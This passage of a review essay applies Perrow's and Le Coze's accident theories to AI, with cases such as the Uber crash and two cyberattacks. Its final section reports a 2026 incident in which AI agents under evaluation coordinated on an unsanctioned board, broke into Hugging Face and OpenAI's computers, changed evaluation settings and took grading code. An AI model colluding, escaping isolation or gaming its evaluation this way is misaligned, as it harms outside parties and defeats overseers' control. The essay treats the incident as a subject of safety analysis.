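Le Coze separates process safety from occupational safety, which is the protection of workers from injury and illness. Subcontracting has a much worse record in occupational safety. The extreme case is the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which killed more than 1,100 people, many of them making clothes for Western brands. Research in the United States has also found more accidents in subcontracted work in mining and telecommunications. People at the bottom of a long chain of contractors often have too little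 bargaining power to refuse a dangerous job.

Le Coze suggests that companies and regulators control contracted work more tightly when it directly affects a hazardous process. Nuclear regulators, for example, limit subcontracting. His suggestion is plausible, though the control sometimes comes late. The FAA took several years to recognise and regulate the risks of sending aircraft maintenance abroad.

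"Positive correlation" is too strong, because he would need to compare these industries with similar ones that do their work in-house, and few of those are left. A network can also be safe. Airbus is as much a network of networks as Boeing and even shares some suppliers with it, but it had no equivalent of the MAX crashes in those years, so being a network can't be what brought down the two aircraft.

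### Redrawing Perrow's chart

In his fifth chapter, Le Coze rethinks Perrow's chart of complexity and coupling for what he calls "eco-socio-technological systems". The chapter's title describes this as expanding the chart's scale, scope and timeframe.

The Vale dam shows what such an expansion could involve. Dams are on the linear side of Perrow's chart, and the collapse near the town of Brumadinho in January 2019, which killed about 270 people, was physically the failure of one wall of mining waste. On a larger scale, the system includes the dam's multinational owner and the local branch of a German inspection company, which had certified the dam as stable a few months earlier. A wider scope includes the river that the mud polluted. A longer timeframe includes the 37 years over which workers raised the dam in stages, during which it also changed owners.

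The "eco" part also covers damage that nature does to the plant. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded the backup generators, and Le Coze adds that the Japanese authorities were too close to the industry they supervised. He asks whether societies can protect such plants from environmental changes that those societies are causing. Perrow had begun to address this in 1984 when he wrote about "eco-system accidents", in which human activities that seem separate turn out to be linked through nature. In one, an oil drill in Louisiana broke into a salt mine under a lake, and the lake drained into the mine.

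Widening the chart makes it more realistic but harder to use. Perrow could put all dams in one cell because he was looking at the physical system. If owners, auditors and decades of history also count, two dams of identical design may belong in different cells. A regulator then has to study each company before placing it on the chart, so the chart no longer saves the regulator any work.

Nobody can use the concept of a network failure accident to predict which company will fail next, because nearly every large, dangerous operation now involves many firms. Le Coze's four reasons for calling an accident normal have the same limit. The network concept is more useful to investigators, as a prompt to look beyond the cockpit or the control room and ask who supplied the part, who approved it and who was paying them.

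A narrower version might help identify dangerous networks before an accident. In both the Deepwater Horizon and MAX cases, one organisation knew about a weakness, and another relied on the weak part without an effective way to check it. An inspector could look for that combination by asking, for instance, whether the regulator hears from suppliers directly. But Le Coze reports that nuclear inspectors do not speak directly to subcontractors during inspections, and nuclear power is one of his examples of an industry that mostly runs safely. To find out whether the combination distinguishes dangerous networks from safe ones, researchers would have to look for it in networks that have not failed, and Le Coze says there are still few detailed studies of how those work from day to day.

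## Use of the thesis for AI and algorithmic accidents, 2018 to 2026

The MAX's software followed fixed rules that engineers had written. A system that learns its behaviour from data is harder to predict, and some researchers wondered whether such systems would have normal accidents too. They began with Perrow's original theory, and the earliest paper discussed here appeared two years before *Post Normal Accident*.

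### Complexity and coupling in AI

The legal scholar Maas (2018) argued in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* that many uses of AI may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. One reason is that the systems are opaque. By the estimates he cites, software contains 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and machine learning adds behaviour that nobody can formally verify or fully test in simulation. When something goes wrong, the cause might be a sensor, biased training data or a deliberate attack. It may also be unclear what a near miss would look like, so operators could get few warnings to learn from.

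His other reason is that AI systems can act faster than a person can stop them, whether on trading markets, in cyberspace or on a battlefield. Maas doubts that a human supervisor solves this. In the 2003 Gulf War, Patriot air defences with faulty identification systems shot down friendly aircraft. Operators could have refused the wrong requests but approved them out of habit.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, agreed that AI was complex but considered it loosely coupled, because few systems at the time fed one model's output into another. They therefore placed it with universities on Perrow's chart. They expected it to move towards nuclear plants, which are tightly coupled, as companies connected models to each other, to credit cards and to cars.

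Maas and Bianchi and colleagues disagree partly because Maas was thinking of trading programs and weapons, while Bianchi and colleagues were thinking mostly of language software. Leveson and colleagues had objected that Perrow placed each industry at a single point on his chart. That objection is stronger for AI, because AI can be part of almost any industry.

Both papers also treat opacity as if it were nearly the same as interactive complexity. Bianchi and colleagues give the example of machine translation, where older programs worked in separate steps, with checks in between that could catch an error, and newer ones use a single neural network. The newer design is harder to inspect, but a translation program that nobody understands can still be easy to switch off and replace. On Perrow's theory, what the program is connected to matters more than whether anyone understands it.

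Bianchi and colleagues add two dimensions. The first is availability. Few people can build a reactor, but anyone with an ordinary computer can run some AI models, so failures can start almost anywhere. The second is incompleteness, meaning that developers release models that work only up to a certain level of accuracy. Their examples are mostly mild. A child asked Amazon's Alexa for a song and got pornography, and other children used it to order toys without their parents noticing. For a car that takes spoken commands, they suggest a confirmation screen, which would loosen the coupling between the language model and the brakes.

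They did not expect fatal risks from AI any time soon, which is hard to reconcile with deaths that had already happened. A self-driving car had killed a pedestrian in 2018, and they themselves mention a man in India who starved after an automated system denied him food rations.

### Rating a system before it fails

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, tried to turn Perrow's chart into a practical tool. The user lists what an AI controls and, for each item, estimates the tightness of the coupling and the complexity of the interactions. A table converts the two estimates into a risk of system accident, from low to catastrophic. Other scores cover how fast the AI's output takes effect, how well people can see what the AI is doing and how easily they can correct it. To estimate the worst possible damage, the user imagines that an enemy has taken control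 of the AI.

They tried the method on a Roomba vacuum cleaner, on HAL 9000, the fictional computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users manipulated into producing hate speech in 2016. They rated Tay's risk of system accident as catastrophic, one step worse than the rating for HAL's control over the astronauts' life support. This seems less odd given that they estimated damage separately, and their estimate for Tay covers only harm to Microsoft's reputation. Still, Tay is a poor example of a normal accident, because people set out to make it fail.

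The Roomba example shows how hard it is to estimate damage. Williams and Yampolskiy estimated the worst case at about 200 dollars, but added in a footnote that a similar robot had become tangled in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free her.

They recommend less complexity and more centralised control around the AI where the risk is medium or higher. But they also summarise Perrow as saying that centralisation tightens coupling, so centralising control could undo some of the benefit of reducing complexity.

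Maas comes closer to Le Coze's concerns. He points out that developers with a deadline may not report a small anomaly, and that companies may hide incidents for fear of revealing how their AI works. Competitors, especially armies, may cut safety work to deploy first. He also names safer uses, such as advising on prison sentences. A biased program does real harm there, but courts act slowly enough that someone could, in principle, notice the pattern. His remedies, which he calls largely speculative, include slowing AI down outside the setting it was built for and using varied designs so that one fault does not affect every system at once.

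All three papers are mainly arguments. None of them reconstructs an AI accident step by step, as Perrow did with Three Mile Island.

### Uber's fatal test drive

*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) reconstructs the accident of 18 March 2018 in which an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Macrae worked from 48 public documents, including the federal investigation, Uber's safety reviews and press reports based on company sources.

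The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an "other" object, and each time the category changed, it lost the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it registered an emergency. Another function then delayed any response for one second in case of a false alarm. By then a crash was imminent, and Uber had designed the system not to apply emergency braking in that situation because the company expected the human operator to step in. Volvo's own emergency braking system was inactive while Uber's system was driving.

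The operator was looking down shortly before the crash, and, according to records, her phone was streaming a television show. She braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg.

Perrow's two dimensions describe those seconds well. Several functions, each with a sensible purpose, combined badly, and there was almost no time to recover. But the dimensions do not explain why the operator was alone. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months earlier and had no routine way to check that the remaining person was paying attention. It had no safety manager for its road tests, and staff who saw a danger could not halt the tests. Uber had chosen Arizona partly for the state's light regulation, after California revoked the company's licences.

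Macrae sorts the causes into five groups: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people knew or failed to find out) and cultural. Complexity and coupling belong only to the structural group. Much of the rest is close to Le Coze's thesis. If senior managers decided to cut the crew, that decision looks like an error from the top, and the unused Volvo brake raises questions about how two companies' safety systems fitted together. Macrae apparently reached these conclusions without using Le Coze's work. He calls his framework provisional because it comes from a single crash that investigators examined in unusual detail.

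### Le Coze on digital safety

Le Coze himself turned to AI in *Safety in the Digital Age*, a 2023 collection he edited with the Norwegian safety researcher Stian Antonsen. In the opening chapter, they mostly ask questions, such as who holds authority when a machine takes over a decision, and how inspectors and accident investigators should deal with algorithms. They warn against technological determinism, the fault Le Coze had found in Perrow. They also consider business strategy, suggesting that self-driving cars could turn carmakers into minor players in an industry that data companies control.

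The closing chapter develops the idea of a "migration of risk". As an industry becomes more digital, its safety comes to depend on people nobody used to count as part of the hazardous system, such as programmers, data analysts and computer modellers. One example is the administrative staff of an organisation that runs critical infrastructure. Careless handling of information in an office is not dangerous in itself, but it can become so through the office's links to other systems.

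Le Coze and Antonsen add that chains of digital suppliers can grow so long that it becomes virtually impossible to say where the system ends. This extends Le Coze's idea of a network failure accident to software, although the chapter does not use that term. It also returns to the boundary problem that Silvast and Kelman raised about Perrow, since an investigator who cannot say where the system ends can always find another responsible party further along the chain. The editors recommend studying particular relationships closely and then asking which larger trend each one belongs to. This is sensible advice, but investigators would still need a way to decide when to stop looking.

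They also worry about power inside companies. Sensors in clothing or vehicles may protect workers, but managers can use the same data to watch and direct them. If this weakens the workforce as a group, employees may have less say over safety. Le Coze had seen something similar at BP. This is a reasonable suspicion for now, but the chapter describes no accident in which digital monitoring had this effect.

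### Evidence from hospitals and cyberattacks

Two other chapters in the collection are about particular systems. Mark Sujan, in *Looking at the Safety of AI from a Systems Perspective*, describes two projects in the English health service, neither of which involved an accident.

The first concerned AI-driven pumps that would give drugs to intensive care patients and adjust the doses automatically. Sujan's team interviewed patients and staff at a hospital with 16 intensive care beds. The unit had already found that staff became worse at calculating doses by hand after it introduced simpler automatic pumps. An autonomous pump would also replace the second nurse who checks each dose, and nurses often used that check to teach and discuss. The AI would need complete patient records, but records often have gaps.

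The second project concerned software that detects signs of cardiac arrest in emergency calls. In a test on past calls from Copenhagen, it recognised 84 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent for human call handlers, with slightly more false alarms. In a randomised trial, however, call handlers using the software were no better at recognising cardiac arrest. This is the best evidence in the collection that a good component can fail to improve the system around it. Sujan reaches that conclusion by drawing on older research into how people work with automation, and cites neither Perrow nor Le Coze.

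Sarah Backman's chapter, *Normal Cyber-Crises*, has the clearest link to both. Backman takes four layers from Le Coze's 2015 article (technology, cognition, organisation and the wider "macro" level) and looks for complexity and coupling in each. She interviewed five senior experts from Sweden, Britain and the United States and examined two attacks.

In December 2015, hackers cut the power to 230,000 customers in Ukraine. The operators restored it within three to six hours by switching to manual control, which they could do because parts of the grid were not yet digital. In July 2021, criminals used a weakness in Kaseya's software to lock the computers of hundreds of businesses that depended on it. The Swedish grocery chain Coop had no other way to take payments and closed most of its 800 shops.

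The comparison supports Perrow's advice to keep some slack, since the organisation with a manual fallback recovered within hours. It is weaker evidence for normal accidents. In both cases an attacker looked for and used the hidden connections, so complexity and coupling explain how the damage spread better than why it began. Neither case involved AI. Backman uses Le Coze mainly to sort her material. She discusses suppliers at the macro level but does not examine how Kaseya's or Coop's leaders came to accept the dependence.

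### Who uses which ideas

| Work | Case or argument | Ideas it uses | Cites Le Coze? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maas | Argument | Coupling; competition between organisations | No |
| Williams and Yampolskiy | Argument, with three worked examples | Coupling | No |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Argument, with short examples | Coupling; worldwide availability | No |
| Macrae | Case: Uber crash | Coupling; management; regulation | Apparently not |
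| Le Coze and Antonsen, opening and closing chapters | Argument | Networks; power; large-scale trends | Yes, other works |
| Sujan | Two cases, no accidents | People and AI as one system | No |
| Backman | Interviews and two cyberattacks | Coupling; suppliers; global scale | Yes, the 2015 article |

None of these works appears to cite *Post Normal Accident*. Maas wrote before the book was published, but the others could have cited it. Even Le Coze's own two chapters on digital safety do not cite it. Some of its themes have still entered the discussion of AI through Macrae's study of Uber's management and Maas's remarks on competition.

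### A trial case: the Hugging Face break-in

An incident from 2026 illustrates what the book's approach might add, though none of the works in the table makes this comparison.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI adds, in an account quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #195*, that on 19 July five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading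 code.

Perrow's idea of complexity fits the message board. OpenAI's test relied on isolation, but the board linked agents that were supposed to be separate, as the cargo and engines of the *Dauntless Colocotronis* were supposed to be. The agents could also build on one another's work, so one agent's success could spread. Three years earlier, Bianchi and colleagues had described AI that was much more loosely connected.

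The system's coupling is harder to judge because it depends on how much time passed between the first messages and the attack, and on whether anyone who could have stopped it was watching. If the attack came within minutes and no human was monitoring, the system would fit well in Perrow's category of complex, tightly coupled systems. Several days of readable messages would suggest that people had time to act and missed the chance.

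The theory also fits less well because these agents, unlike the valves and pumps at Three Mile Island, were pursuing a goal and looked for ways around the safety system. In this they resembled Backman's hackers, except that they came from inside OpenAI's own test. OpenAI did not intend the harm, so the break-in still counts as a systemic AI accident, but calling it an unlucky combination of small faults would leave out the agents' part in it.

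An investigator following Le Coze's approach would begin further back, with the decision to run so many agents at once. They would ask who approved the test, what those people had heard about weaknesses in the isolation, and whether a deadline or a rival's progress affected the schedule. They would also ask whether safety staff had objected and whether they had the authority to stop the test. If managers knew about the intrusion into OpenAI's own computers before the attack on Hugging Face, they had a warning comparable to the ones BP received about Texas City.

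Another company's test harmed Hugging Face. An investigator would need to find out whether the two companies had any agreement about such tests, who noticed the intrusion first, and how quickly one told the other. The investigator would also need to find out whether outside suppliers provided some of the computers or the monitoring, and whether regulators knew about tests on this scale.

Without those facts, blaming competition or investors would be premature. Other AI companies face similar pressures, as BP's rivals did. A convincing account would have to show how pressure changed a particular decision about the test, as the promise to Southwest changed a decision at Boeing.

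Court proceedings may reveal some of this. The *Los Angeles Times* (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* that the state sued on 16 November and called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the state is right, Perrow would probably have classed the break-in as preventable, though it could still be normal in Le Coze's sense.
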